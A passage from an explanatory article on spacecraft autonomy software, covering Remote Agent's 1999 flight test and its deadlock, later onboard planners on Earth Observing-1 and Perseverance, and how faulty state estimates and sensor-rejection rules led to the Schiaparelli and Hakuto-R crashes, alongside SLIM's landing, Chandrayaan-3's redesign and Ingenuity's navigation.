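The same limit would have applied to Mars Global Surveyor's hot battery. If a program like Livingstone had a model that listed overcharging as the only cause of a hot battery, it could have ruled out overcharging when the battery stayed hot, but its new diagnosis would have been "unknown". It could not have worked out that the orbiter needed to turn unless somebody had included heating by sunlight in the model.

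Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that they had no method for describing what Remote Agent would do in new situations, so they found it hard to specify the limits within which it was certain to act correctly. Small changes to the models needed laborious checking because different parts could rest on conflicting, unstated assumptions.

### Preparing for the flight

The Deep Space 1 project took several precautions. Remote Agent controlled only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches. A single command, either from Earth or from the ordinary fault protection, could shut it down. Remote Agent reacted to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the fault protection, so it could respond first. If it took too long, the fault protection would end the experiment and handle the fault itself.

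Engineers try to test every path through conventional flight software, but Remote Agent's developers could not. *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* (Smith, Millar and colleagues, 1999) argued before the flight that there were far too many situations to test, and recommended testing selected scenarios and checking the models separately. The value of the tests depended heavily on which scenarios were chosen. For example, the planner's tests had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take more than an hour, and such differences sometimes left the planner unable to find a plan in time.

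The team discovered this late and concentrated on whether the planner would work if a fault forced it to start again at any moment of the two-day test. There were 172,800 possible starting times, one for each second. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them, which revealed two more bugs. The team estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of starting times and prepared a procedure for that case.

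The original schedule had a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day test. The team cut the main test to two days to meet new limits on how it could command the spacecraft. On 6 May 1999, an unrelated anomaly put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also wanted more time to prepare for an asteroid flyby in July. That left only the week of 17 May, so the team skipped the 12-hour trial.

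### The test of 17 to 21 May 1999

Remote Agent took control shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Deep Space 1 was about 120 million kilometres from Earth, and a round-trip signal took more than 13 minutes.

The first surprise came during planning, when the planner abandoned and retried partial schedules far more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before. This worried the team, but the cause was harmless. The spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it found a correct plan.

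Real faults could not be relied on to occur during the test, so the team inserted false readings to simulate four of them.

| Date | Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Tried several times to switch it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use |
| 21 May | Electronics unit not communicating | Reset the unit |
| 21 May | Faulty sensor on a healthy device | Identified the sensor as the faulty part |
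| 21 May | Thruster stuck closed | Changed to a way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation that did not need that thruster |

The thruster fault shows that an incomplete diagnosis can be useful. In the scenario the developers had prepared, Livingstone used the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault down to two valves. It could not determine which one was stuck, but the same change of control mode would work in either case.

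After the camera fault, Remote Agent took its asteroid pictures, turned the spacecraft and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. Its executive had stopped issuing commands. The spacecraft was healthy, and by the team's estimate Remote Agent had already met 70 per cent of its objectives.

Rayman (1999) writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the operators decided to leave the spacecraft alone at first because any intervention might destroy evidence. They sent only commands that would help them learn more about the software's condition, and some of the replies provided clues. They ended the run late on Tuesday afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, then switched the engine off.

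The second run, on Friday 21 May, lasted six hours. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives 29 hours for the first run, which makes 35 hours of flight in total. The second run included the other three simulated faults and one real one. As the engine was preparing to start, a message confirming one of the steps failed to reach Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. According to Rayman, it correctly sent the engine no further commands and continued with the rest of the plan. The engine did not fire, but the objectives did not depend on this because it had already fired on the first run.

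Bernard and colleagues could not determine how the message got lost. They had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the engine's readings at intervals would have corrected the estimate, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

### Why the executive stopped

The executive ran several tasks at once, and the error lay in the way two of them exchanged signals. Each signal increased a counter. One of the tasks used the counter to decide whether it could go to sleep:

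1. It compared the counter with the value it had last recorded.
2. If the counter had not changed, it went to sleep until the next signal.
3. When a signal woke it, it recorded the new count, sent a signal to the other task and started again.

The failure occurred when the second task sent its signal after the first task had made its comparison but before it had gone to sleep. The comparison had found nothing new, so the first task went to sleep and missed the signal. The second task then waited for a reply, which the first would send only after another signal. Each task was waiting for the other, which programmers call a deadlock. The remedy is to make the comparison and going to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

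Engineers on Earth found the error by late Tuesday afternoon. Remote Agent sent a short message for each significant event, and these showed them that it was still running, that it had not abandoned its plan and that the problem was more than one missed command. According to the technical report, the messages were very useful to the people making the diagnosis. Livingstone could not diagnose the bug from its own model, which covered only spacecraft hardware and did not describe the executive's program. JPL's announcement claimed more than the report supports, giving the software much of the credit and quoting a developer who said that it had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug.

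The team wrote a correction the same week, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because there had not been time to test it properly. Changing software that had been through months of testing could introduce a new fault. Before the flight, the board that reviewed changes to Remote Agent had rejected six of the last ten proposed changes for similar reasons. The team instead designed and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours overnight, along with a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock happened again.

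The project considered another deadlock very unlikely, because the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without one. That evidence was weaker than it looked. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadlock, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs. The exact timing of the tasks also depended on the computer and the other programs running on it, and conditions in flight differed from those on the ground. In flight, the software had deadlocked once in about 20 hours. Assuming a constant rate, the chance of another deadlock within six hours was

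$$1 - e^{-6/20} \approx 26\%$$

A single event allows only a very rough estimate, and the true risk may have been far lower. Flying again was still reasonable, because a second deadlock would have endangered the experiment more than the spacecraft.

### An error that a model checker had already found elsewhere

Two years before the flight, another group at Ames had examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that takes a simplified version of some software and works through every order in which its steps can happen. Even two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary tests cover only the orders that happen to occur.

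In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. This took 12 person-weeks, but the model checker then needed no more than 20 seconds to explore a version of the model. It found five errors in how tasks ran alongside one another, one of which only wasted time by running some code twice.

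One of the other four errors had the same form as the later flight error. A task that watched for broken conditions on the spacecraft checked for new signals, found none and decided to sleep, but a signal could arrive after the check and before the task slept. The group recommended the same remedy, which was to make the check and the decision to sleep uninterruptible.

The flight error was in a different part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 study ended. The group set out to evaluate the method, and it had neither the task nor the resources to check all of Remote Agent.

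After the deadlock, the group tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had already identified it. On the Friday of the second run, one team began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday, they gave these to a second team without saying where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning, the second team had built a small model and the checker had found the deadlock. Members of both teams had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error, so their experience helped along with the exhaustive checking. Even so, the result suggests that checking the new code this way before launch could have caught the error.

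### How much the flight proved

Remote Agent met all its objectives, as its developers claimed. It showed in space that the software could make plans on board, carry them out, detect and repair faults, and plan again after a failure. The original scenario changed several times at short notice, but because Remote Agent worked from goals, the team could write a new test overnight. Pandu Nayak, deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, said working out a new plan on the ground would have taken days.

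The test provides much less evidence about unforeseen failures. The developers had chosen all four faults, put them in the models and rehearsed them on the ground, although Remote Agent had no advance notice of the stuck camera, which Rayman called a surprise. The two real failures, the deadlock and the lost message, arose in Remote Agent or its connection to the flight software. People had to deal with the deadlock. The lost message did no harm, but Remote Agent didn't find out that its estimate was wrong. An outside assessment in *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes the test as a restricted experiment that demonstrated important capabilities and exposed a problem requiring attention from the ground.

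Livingstone, the most novel part of the software, accounted for only 85 of the project's 580 reports of bugs and requested changes, and very few of these came late in development. The deadlock came from the ordinary code needed to run the reasoning, not from Livingstone itself. Better diagnosis may therefore help a spacecraft survive more hardware failures while also adding new ways for its software to fail.

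### Later planners, from Earth orbit to Mars

Later missions adopted onboard planning more readily than model-based diagnosis. From 2003, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite carried software that examined the satellite's images and could change its observing plan in response to events such as volcanic eruptions. Its planner, JPL's CASPER, could revise a plan continually as conditions and goals changed. The software responded mostly to scientific opportunities.

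Two decades later, a planner took over the daily schedule of Perseverance, the NASA rover that has explored Mars since 2021. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains the problem the planner solves. Operators cannot predict exactly how long an activity will take or how cold a motor will be, so they used to leave generous margins in the schedule. As a result, the rover often sat idle, and just staying awake uses more power than its generator supplies.

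The planner moves activities earlier or later, decides when the rover sleeps and schedules the heating of motors and instruments. It draws up a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes at an unexpected time, and at set intervals. Unlike Remote Agent's planner, it doesn't move an activity after placing it in the schedule it is building. It may therefore miss a better schedule, but the engineers could prove that its search always finishes.

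Chien and Gregg Rabideau, both members of the Perseverance planning team, had also contributed to Remote Agent. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning software for CADRE, a technology demonstration on the lunar surface.

The team introduced the planner gradually. In its first test on Mars, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). When it took over regular operations on 5 October 2023, it could change the times of activities but not their order. Later, the team let it reorder them and add optional ones when there was enough time and energy. The team has never switched on some of the planner's features, because their benefits did not justify the work of testing and supporting them.

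By March 2025, operators had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, including its tools on Earth, but none forced them to stop using it. Some problems arose because the planner followed its constraints too literally. For example, it kept the rover's computer awake to avoid charging the battery beyond its limit, which drained the battery more than diverting the surplus power would have.

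The planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025, and more than 400 plans covering 700 Martian days by that December (Chien, 2026). This is far stronger evidence of reliability than 35 hours on Deep Space 1, but the planner does a narrower job. When an activity fails, it rearranges the remaining ones, and people on Earth still investigate the cause. The team has also gone back to the old method during solar conjunction.

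Perseverance can usually wait for that investigation because a rover parked on Mars is in little immediate danger. Remote Agent could also leave Deep Space 1 in standby while it spent up to an hour and a half on a new plan. Bernard and colleagues considered their planner too slow for situations that required a response within seconds or a few minutes. For critical phases such as entering orbit, they recommended running the executive and Livingstone on board with plans prepared in advance.

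## Schiaparelli, Hakuto-R and SLIM: landing software when the sensors disagree

A lander cannot spend an hour working out a new plan, as Deep Space 1 could. Its software works through a fixed sequence of steps, such as releasing a parachute, firing the engines and switching them off, and starts many of them when the lander's calculated height or speed reaches a set value. The calculated height and speed come from the state estimate, the software's running calculation of position, speed, orientation and equipment condition from sensor readings. If the estimated height is wrong by several kilometres, the software can carry out every later step as designed and still destroy the lander. This happened to Schiaparelli at Mars in 2016 and to Hakuto-R Mission 1 at the Moon in 2023.

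### How a lander calculates its height

An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the lander is turning, and accelerometers, which measure the acceleration caused by its engines and the air. Software adds up the turns to get the orientation. It also adds up the accelerations, allowing for gravity, to get the speed, and then uses the speed to get the position. The unit needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated height is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten.

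A radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground afresh each time, so its errors do not build up in this way. However, it measures along its beam, which may not point straight down. To get the height $h$ from the distance $r$, the software needs the angle $\theta$ between the beam and the vertical:

$$h = r \cos\theta$$

The angle comes from the gyroscopes, so an error in the inertial unit can spoil a correct altimeter reading.

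To combine the two, the software predicts the height from the inertial data, compares it with the altimeter's height and corrects the prediction by part of the difference. A common method, the Kalman filter, sets the size of the correction from the expected errors. Suppose the expected error is 160 metres for the prediction and 120 metres for the altimeter, including the effect of uneven ground. The correction is then

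$$\frac{160^2}{160^2 + 120^2} = 64\%$$

of the difference. If the altimeter's height is 300 metres above the prediction, the software raises its estimate by 192 metres.

Before making the correction, the software checks whether the reading is believable. The expected error of the difference is $\sqrt{160^2 + 120^2} = 200$ metres. With a limit of five times the expected error, the software accepts a reading only if

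$$|h_{\text{measured}} - h_{\text{predicted}}| \le 5 \times 200 \text{ m} = 1{,}000 \text{ m}$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a larger difference less than once in a million readings, so such a difference almost always has a cause other than the expected errors.

Now suppose the altimeter's height reading suddenly rises by 3 kilometres. That is 15 times the expected error, so the software rejects the reading. The sensor could be faulty, or the lander could have just passed over the edge of a cliff.

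| Cause | Predicted height | Altimeter height | True height | Result of rejecting the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 2 km | 5 km | 2 km | The estimate stays correct |
| Real cliff | 2 km | 5 km | 5 km | The estimate is 3 km too low |

The test uses only the predicted height and the altimeter height, which are the same in both rows, so it cannot distinguish the two causes. If the ground beyond the cliff is flat, the next readings also differ from the prediction by 3 kilometres, and the software rejects them. Some designs let the expected error grow while the software is rejecting the altimeter's readings. In this example, the software would start accepting them again once the expected error reached 600 metres, if the lander was still flying by then.

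### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli was a lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA) to practise landing on Mars. It entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and opened its parachute three minutes later. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) chaired the inquiry, and its public report, *ExoMars 2016*, describes what went wrong.

As the parachute filled, it set the lander swinging about 2.5 times a second. For a moment the lander turned faster than the inertial unit could measure, a condition called saturation. The unit raised a warning flag, and while the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. As a result, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

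The error grew so large because the flag stayed on too long. The project team believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when accepting the unit from its supplier. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that preflight simulations had shown was possible, 15 milliseconds would add an error of about 2 degrees. An error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up at that rate. The inquiry concluded that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and that nobody would then have discovered the other weaknesses in the design.

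The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. When the radar came on, it measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software then multiplied this distance by the cosine of the wrong angle. At a true height of 3.7 kilometres, for example, the result is

$$3.7 \text{ km} \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -3.6 \text{ km}$$

which is 3.6 kilometres below the ground.

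The software detected a problem when its check of the radar data against the inertial data failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had expected such a failure to come only from a faulty radar, and the software had no instruction to check its estimate of the lander's orientation. The designers had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after a time limit the software used the radar data anyway.

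| Time on 19 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute opens |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software starts using the radar data despite the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

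The thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. They stopped after three because the rule for switching them off used the lander's energy, which combines height and speed. Per kilogram, with Martian gravity at 3.71 metres per second squared, this is

$$3.71 \times h + \frac{v^2}{2}$$

With a height of −3,600 metres, the sum is negative at any speed below about 163 metres per second, so the software treated the landing as complete and switched on the equipment meant for the surface. Impact came 69 seconds after the radar switched on, far less time than a radio signal takes to travel between Mars and Earth.

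The team had simulated the descent many times with random variations in the conditions. But their model left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, which makes its pull vary, so none of their simulations could show that effect. When NASA engineers ran their own more detailed model for the inquiry, many of the runs exceeded the inertial unit's limit.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023

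Hakuto-R Mission 1, the first lunar lander of the Japanese company ispace, began its descent from a height of about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. At first, the heights from its inertial unit and laser altimeter converged, as they should. The lander then flew over the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the altimeter's reading rose by the same amount.

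ispace (2023) reported a month later that the software had treated the difference as an altimeter fault and ignored the altimeter's readings from then on. According to SpaceNews, Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the engineers had chosen this behaviour to protect the lander from a sensor failure.

The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second and was upright, but it was still about 5 kilometres up when its estimated height reached zero. It continued to descend slowly on its engines until the fuel ran out, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, a powered descent from that height would have taken about 83 minutes. The drop at the crater rim explains 3 of the 5 kilometres of error. With the altimeter's readings rejected, nothing corrected the inertial unit's errors, which may account for some of the rest.

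The short signal delay between the Moon and Earth did not rule out help from controllers, but they would have had to recognise that the rejected readings were correct and get the software to use them again before the fuel ran out. The company worked out the lander's true height only afterwards, from the flight data.

The rejection rule had made more sense for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. Over a plain, a sudden change of 3 kilometres in the altimeter reading almost certainly means that the altimeter has failed. After the critical design review, the formal check of the finished design, in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater, which Ujiie said offered more benefit to the company and its customers. A working altimeter is certain to show such a change when the lander crosses the crater's rim, so the terrain became the most likely explanation,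 but the rule stayed the same. The company found that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American company, had developed the software, but ispace accepted responsibility because it had set the requirements.

The company planned to use the lessons in its second mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Wayward SpaceX rocket slammed into the moon as predicted* (2026) reports that this lander, Resilience, also crashed, in 2025, while Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost, launched on the same rocket, landed safely. The crash alone doesn't show whether the height estimate was at fault again. As of October 2026, another private lander, Griffin, had passed a series of tests but had not yet launched, according to Gohd's *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test* (2026).

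### Why changing the limit cannot prevent both crashes

Schiaparelli's software accepted a false rotation rate, whereas Hakuto-R's rejected a correct height. Loosening the limits on which sensor readings the software accepts makes it less likely to reject a correct reading but more likely to accept a false one.

In the worked example, raising the limit from 5 to 16 times the expected error would allow differences of up to 3.2 kilometres. The software would then accept the reading at the cliff. It would also accept readings from a faulty altimeter that were 3 kilometres too high, and the lander might reach the ground before it had finished braking. A tighter limit would protect the lander better from this fault, but would more often reject readings that reflected real changes in the terrain.

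On Schiaparelli, a tighter limit on the height comparison would have made no difference, because the comparison had already failed. A looser limit would have let the negative height through sooner. The comparison could show that something was wrong, but the software also needed a way to tell which inputs to discard.

The Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R teams had both prepared for a faulty altimeter, but in both crashes the altimeter was working. ESA's designers had the software use suspect readings after a delay, because a landing was impossible without them, while Hakuto-R's designers had the software discard such readings. Both choices are defensible if the altimeter is the only part that can be wrong.

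### Information that could separate a fault from a cliff

Some errors are easy to detect because the result is physically impossible. Tolker-Nielsen's report recommends checking that the height is not negative, that it does not change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, and that a descending lander does not accelerate faster than gravity allows. The radar echoes from the ground were another clue, because the lander could not have received them if it had really been upside down.

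A check of this kind also needs a prepared response. If Schiaparelli's software had merely rejected the negative height, it would still have had no correct height for starting the engines. The inquiry thought the lander might still have landed after the saturation by using the radar to work out which way was down. That would have required a backup landing mode, which the designers had not written.

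A check for negative heights might not have helped Hakuto-R, whose estimated height was zero. A more useful check would have been whether the lander had touched the ground. If it was still descending a minute after its estimated height reached zero, the estimate must have been wrong. The software could also have compared the change in altimeter readings after the jump with the lander's speed of descent. If a lander descends at 20 metres per second over flat ground, a working altimeter's reading falls by 200 metres in ten seconds, while a stuck one's stays the same. This comparison would expose many faults, although not one that added a constant 3 kilometres to every reading.

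A second altimeter could help too. If each altimeter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during the descent, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. They are even less likely to show the same false jump at the same moment, so two matching jumps would suggest a real change in the terrain. But this only works if the same event is unlikely to disrupt both sensors. Schiaparelli carried two sets of radar electronics but only one inertial unit, and a second unit of the same type would probably have saturated during the same swing. The accelerometers offered a better check on the gyroscopes. They also registered the lander's rotation, because the unit sat away from its centre of gravity, and investigators used their data after the crash to confirm that the gyroscopes had worked properly.

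With a terrain map, the software can predict the drop at a crater rim, so the predicted and measured heights rise together and the difference stays within the limit. This requires an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the lander's horizontal position. If a lander travelling at 100 metres per second is 500 metres ahead of or behind its estimated position, the drop comes five seconds earlier or later than predicted, and the software has to tolerate the mismatch for that long. A map would have addressed the problem on Hakuto-R but would not have corrected Schiaparelli's estimate of its orientation.

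In January 2024, SLIM, a small lander from the Japanese space agency JAXA, found its position by comparing pictures from its cameras with crater maps. The maps were made from the measurements of several lunar orbiters (Ishida, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025, *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon SLIM*). Sakai, the project manager, reports in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing* (2024) that one match during braking changed the estimated height by about 200 metres and a later one by about 1 kilometre. The second change would have been right at the limit in the worked example, but a match with a pattern of craters is stronger evidence than a single distance measurement, because a wrong position would rarely fit the whole pattern.

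All 14 matches on the way down were correct, and the team never had to send a correction. On Earth, computers repeated the calculations with other methods, and three team members compared the results by eye. Tasker's *Landing on the Moon* describes a special four-key keyboard that one of them used to report each result quickly because, he explained, it would have been too late to fix a mistake once SLIM had begun to correct its course.

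### SLIM, 2024: landing without one engine nozzle

SLIM was about 50 metres above the Moon when the nozzle of one of its two main engines broke off. Total thrust fell to about 55 per cent. The lander still reached the surface 34 seconds later, about 55 metres from its target. It was in working order but came to rest nose down.

*Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing* (Sakai, 2024) gives a likely cause of the damage to one of SLIM's main engine nozzles. To save weight, SLIM had no device to keep its fuel pressure constant, so the pressure fell as the tank emptied. Near the end of the descent, the small auxiliary thrusters started at the same time as the main engines, and the pressure dropped further. One main engine failed to ignite, and unburned propellant collected in it for about a second, until the auxiliary thrusters stopped and the pressure recovered.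 The propellant then ignited all at once, and the shock damaged the nozzle. Simulations and flight data agree with this explanation. According to JAXA, the engine was not designed for such a shock.

SLIM's designers had not foreseen what caused the abnormal event, but they had prepared for some of its effects. Sakai, Sawai and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)*, write that the software detected the event and switched to an emergency mode. It then released two small rovers at a height of about 5 metres, following a sequence written for abnormal situations.

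Feedback control handled much of the remaining work. A feedback controller continually compares the lander's estimated speed, position and orientation with the desired values and adjusts the engines and thrusters to reduce the difference. It can do this without identifying what caused the difference. In the same collection as the crater maps, Ito, Ueda and colleagues describe steering software designed to correct large deviations from the planned path. After the nozzle broke, the off-centre thrust of the remaining engine pushed SLIM sideways, and the software tilted the lander to reduce the drift.

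| Part of the response | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Thrust from a second engine | Prepared: the two-engine design provided some redundancy |
| Detecting the problem and changing mode | Prepared: emergency mode in the onboard software |
| Releasing the rovers | Prepared: sequence for abnormal situations |
| Tilting to reduce the sideways drift | Mainly feedback control, working within the emergency mode |
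| Saving the battery after landing | Prepared: procedure carried out by people on Earth |
| Trying out the scientific camera that night | Decided by people on Earth once the data were safe |

The line between the emergency mode and feedback control is partly a matter of interpretation. JAXA's accounts describe a general emergency mode and no response specific to a lost nozzle, but that mode may have changed the controller's settings.

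Feedback control worked on SLIM because the state estimate was still good. The lander calculated that it was about 55 metres east of the target, which closely matched later images from orbit. On Hakuto-R, Ujiie said, guidance and control also worked properly, but they were bringing the lander to a stop at the wrong height.

The timing was also fortunate, because the propulsion system had done 98 per cent of its work by then. One engine produced only about as much thrust as SLIM's weight on the Moon, so it could keep the descent slow but could barely brake. Earlier in the descent, SLIM would have carried more fuel and been too heavy for one engine to hold up. Even at 50 metres, feedback could not fully compensate for the missing thrust. SLIM touched down at 1.4 metres per second, more gently than planned, but JAXA's *Outcome for the Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)'s Moon Landing*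 (2024) attributes its final position to a sideways speed and a tilt outside the range it was designed for.

SLIM's solar panels faced west, away from the morning Sun. The team had a procedure for a landing without solar power, which gave priority to downloading the data. After the download, they had enough charge left to try the camera. They then disconnected the battery at 12 per cent, a threshold they had set in advance. When the Sun moved west eight days later, SLIM started up again.

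### Chandrayaan-2 and Chandrayaan-3: designing for errors of any cause

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) lost its first lunar lander, Vikram, on 6 September 2019, during the Chandrayaan-2 mission. The lander's engines produced more thrust than the designers had allowed for. K. Sivan, then ISRO's chairman, explains in Science Chronicle's *What helped Vikram lander to soft-land on the moon* (2025) that the guidance software could not handle such a large deviation and commanded full thrust when it should have halved the thrust. The lander then needed to turn sharply to get back on course, but the software limited how fast it could turn, and the lander reached the ground before completing the correction. According to Sivan, the landing would have succeeded if any one of the three problems had been absent.

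His successor, S. Somanath, also blamed the small target area, 500 metres square, which the lander sped up to reach although it was already close to the ground. In Rediff's *ISRO opts for 'failure-based' design for Chandrayaan-3* (2023), he said the engineers had limited the turning rate because they never expected to need faster turns. This limit, like the rejection limit on Hakuto-R, was based on the expected flight. NYU Tandon's *When all the windows align*, a report of a talk he gave in 2025, adds that motors responded too slowly and thrust was unequal between the engines, and says the result was a tumble that the lander could not correct.

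For Chandrayaan-3, ISRO switched from what Somanath called a "success-based" design to a "failure-based" one. The engineers asked what could go wrong with the sensors, engines, algorithms and calculations, and programmed responses to these cases. NDTV's *Chandrayaan-3's Big Upgrade To Tackle What Went Wrong Last Time* quotes him as saying they had also added ways to land when measurements were unavailable.

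Other changes did not depend on listing possible failures in advance. ISRO removed the limit on turning and enlarged the landing area to about 4 by 2.4 kilometres, nearly 40 times the original area. It strengthened the legs and raised the vertical landing speed they had to withstand from 2 to 3 metres per second, which more than doubles the impact energy. It added fuel for reaching another site, and put solar panels on more sides so that the lander would have power in any resting position, which would also have helped SLIM. These margins give some protection whether an engine, a sensor or a software mistake has put the lander off course.

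The changes also made the lander about 250 kilograms heavier. ISRO could accept the extra mass because Chandrayaan-3, unlike its predecessor, did not have to carry a new orbiter. The lander touched down safely in August 2023. One success does not show which changes were necessary, or how the lander would have coped with a serious fault. A wider landing area and stronger legs would not have saved Hakuto-R, whose height estimate was wrong by 5 kilometres.

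## Ingenuity's last flight, 2024: camera navigation over unfamiliar ground

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA's Perseverance rover carried to Mars, navigated by comparing its pictures only with one another, whereas SLIM compared its pictures of the Moon with stored crater maps. In 2021 Ingenuity became the first aircraft to fly on another planet. NASA had planned up to five test flights within 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 in almost three years. The last one ended in a crash on 18 January 2024, after the navigation software ran short of features on the ground to track.

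Operators sent the route in advance, and the software flew it alone. No flight lasted more than three minutes, about the time a signal takes to reach Mars when the planet is closest to Earth.

### How Ingenuity measured its speed

A helicopter tips over without constant control, so Ingenuity's software adjusted the rotor blades 500 times a second. To do this it needed a good state estimate. As on a lander, the estimate started from an inertial unit, whose errors accumulate. A laser altimeter corrected the height and the vertical speed, but only the camera could correct the sideways speed. Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter*, describe how this worked:

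1. The software took a reference picture of the ground and picked out corner-like points with strong contrast, up to 28 in each of nine sections of the picture.
2. It calculated where each point lay on the ground, assuming that the ground was a flat surface with a known slope.
3. The camera took 30 pictures a second. For each new picture, the software used the inertial data to predict where the points should appear, then searched nearby for the patch of pixels around each one.
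4. It discarded points whose movement did not fit that of the others.
5. A Kalman filter used the remaining differences between predicted and actual positions to correct the speed, position and orientation, along with the estimated errors of the inertial sensors.

The software switched to a new reference picture every third of a second, according to Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*. Each pixel covered an angle of about 0.0036 radians. Suppose the helicopter is level at a height of 12 metres, and a stone directly below it shifts by 5 pixels in a third of a second. The helicopter's sideways speed is then

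$$\frac{5 \times 0.0036 \times 12 \text{ m}}{1/3 \text{ s}} \approx 0.65 \text{ m/s}$$

This calculation assumes that the ground is textured and flat. The software needs texture to find the same stone again, since one patch of smooth sand looks much like the next. If the stone sits on a rise 3 metres high, it is only 9 metres below the camera, and the true speed is 0.49 metres per second.

The designers accepted both limits. Brockers, Delaune and colleagues explain in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that the designers kept Ingenuity's navigation simple to reduce risk and cost, and that it suited only benign, flat and level terrain. The original plan was to fly only where the ground's height varied by no more than about a tenth of the flight height, and to land only in areas people had already inspected.

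### Early trouble in the air

On 22 May 2021, 54 seconds into Flight 6, one picture got lost between the camera and the navigation software. Every later picture had the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by one picture interval, a thirtieth of a second, each point on the ground would have been 13 centimetres from its predicted position at the planned speed of 4 metres per second. The software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

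Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the chief pilot Håvard Grip, credits several design margins. The designers had built the control system to stay stable despite large errors, including errors in timing. The power supply, the rotors and the motors that set the blade angles could meet the extra demand. The software also ignored the camera during the last metre of every descent, originally as a precaution against dust. Once the software stopped using the mistimed pictures, the helicopter levelled out and touched down at its normal speed.

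On Flight 9, that July, the team deliberately broke the flat-ground assumption with a route that dipped into an eroded crater and crossed sloping ground. They simulated the flight beforehand, slowed the helicopter at the crater's edge and enlarged the landing area to a radius of 50 metres. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre, as NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* reports.

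In 2023, a different timing problem interrupted Flight 53 and triggered Ingenuity's first emergency landing. The helicopter had no true safe mode because it could neither stay in the air for long nor fly without control, so its prepared response to any serious anomaly was to land at once. This worked on Flight 53, but it might not have worked a month earlier. NASA's *The Long Wait* describes how a software update had allowed the helicopter to steer away from hazards while landing, including in an emergency. Engineers then discovered that hazard avoidance and emergency landing could interact fatally, and they disabled hazard avoidance for emergency landings shortly before Flight 53.

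### Flights 70 to 72

By December 2023 Ingenuity had reached a field of sand ripples. On Flight 70, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, later said the navigation system had begun to have trouble on that flight, but no more than the team had seen before.

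Flight 71, on 6 January 2024, ended in an emergency landing. SpaceNews reports that Ingenuity hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but showed no sign of damage.

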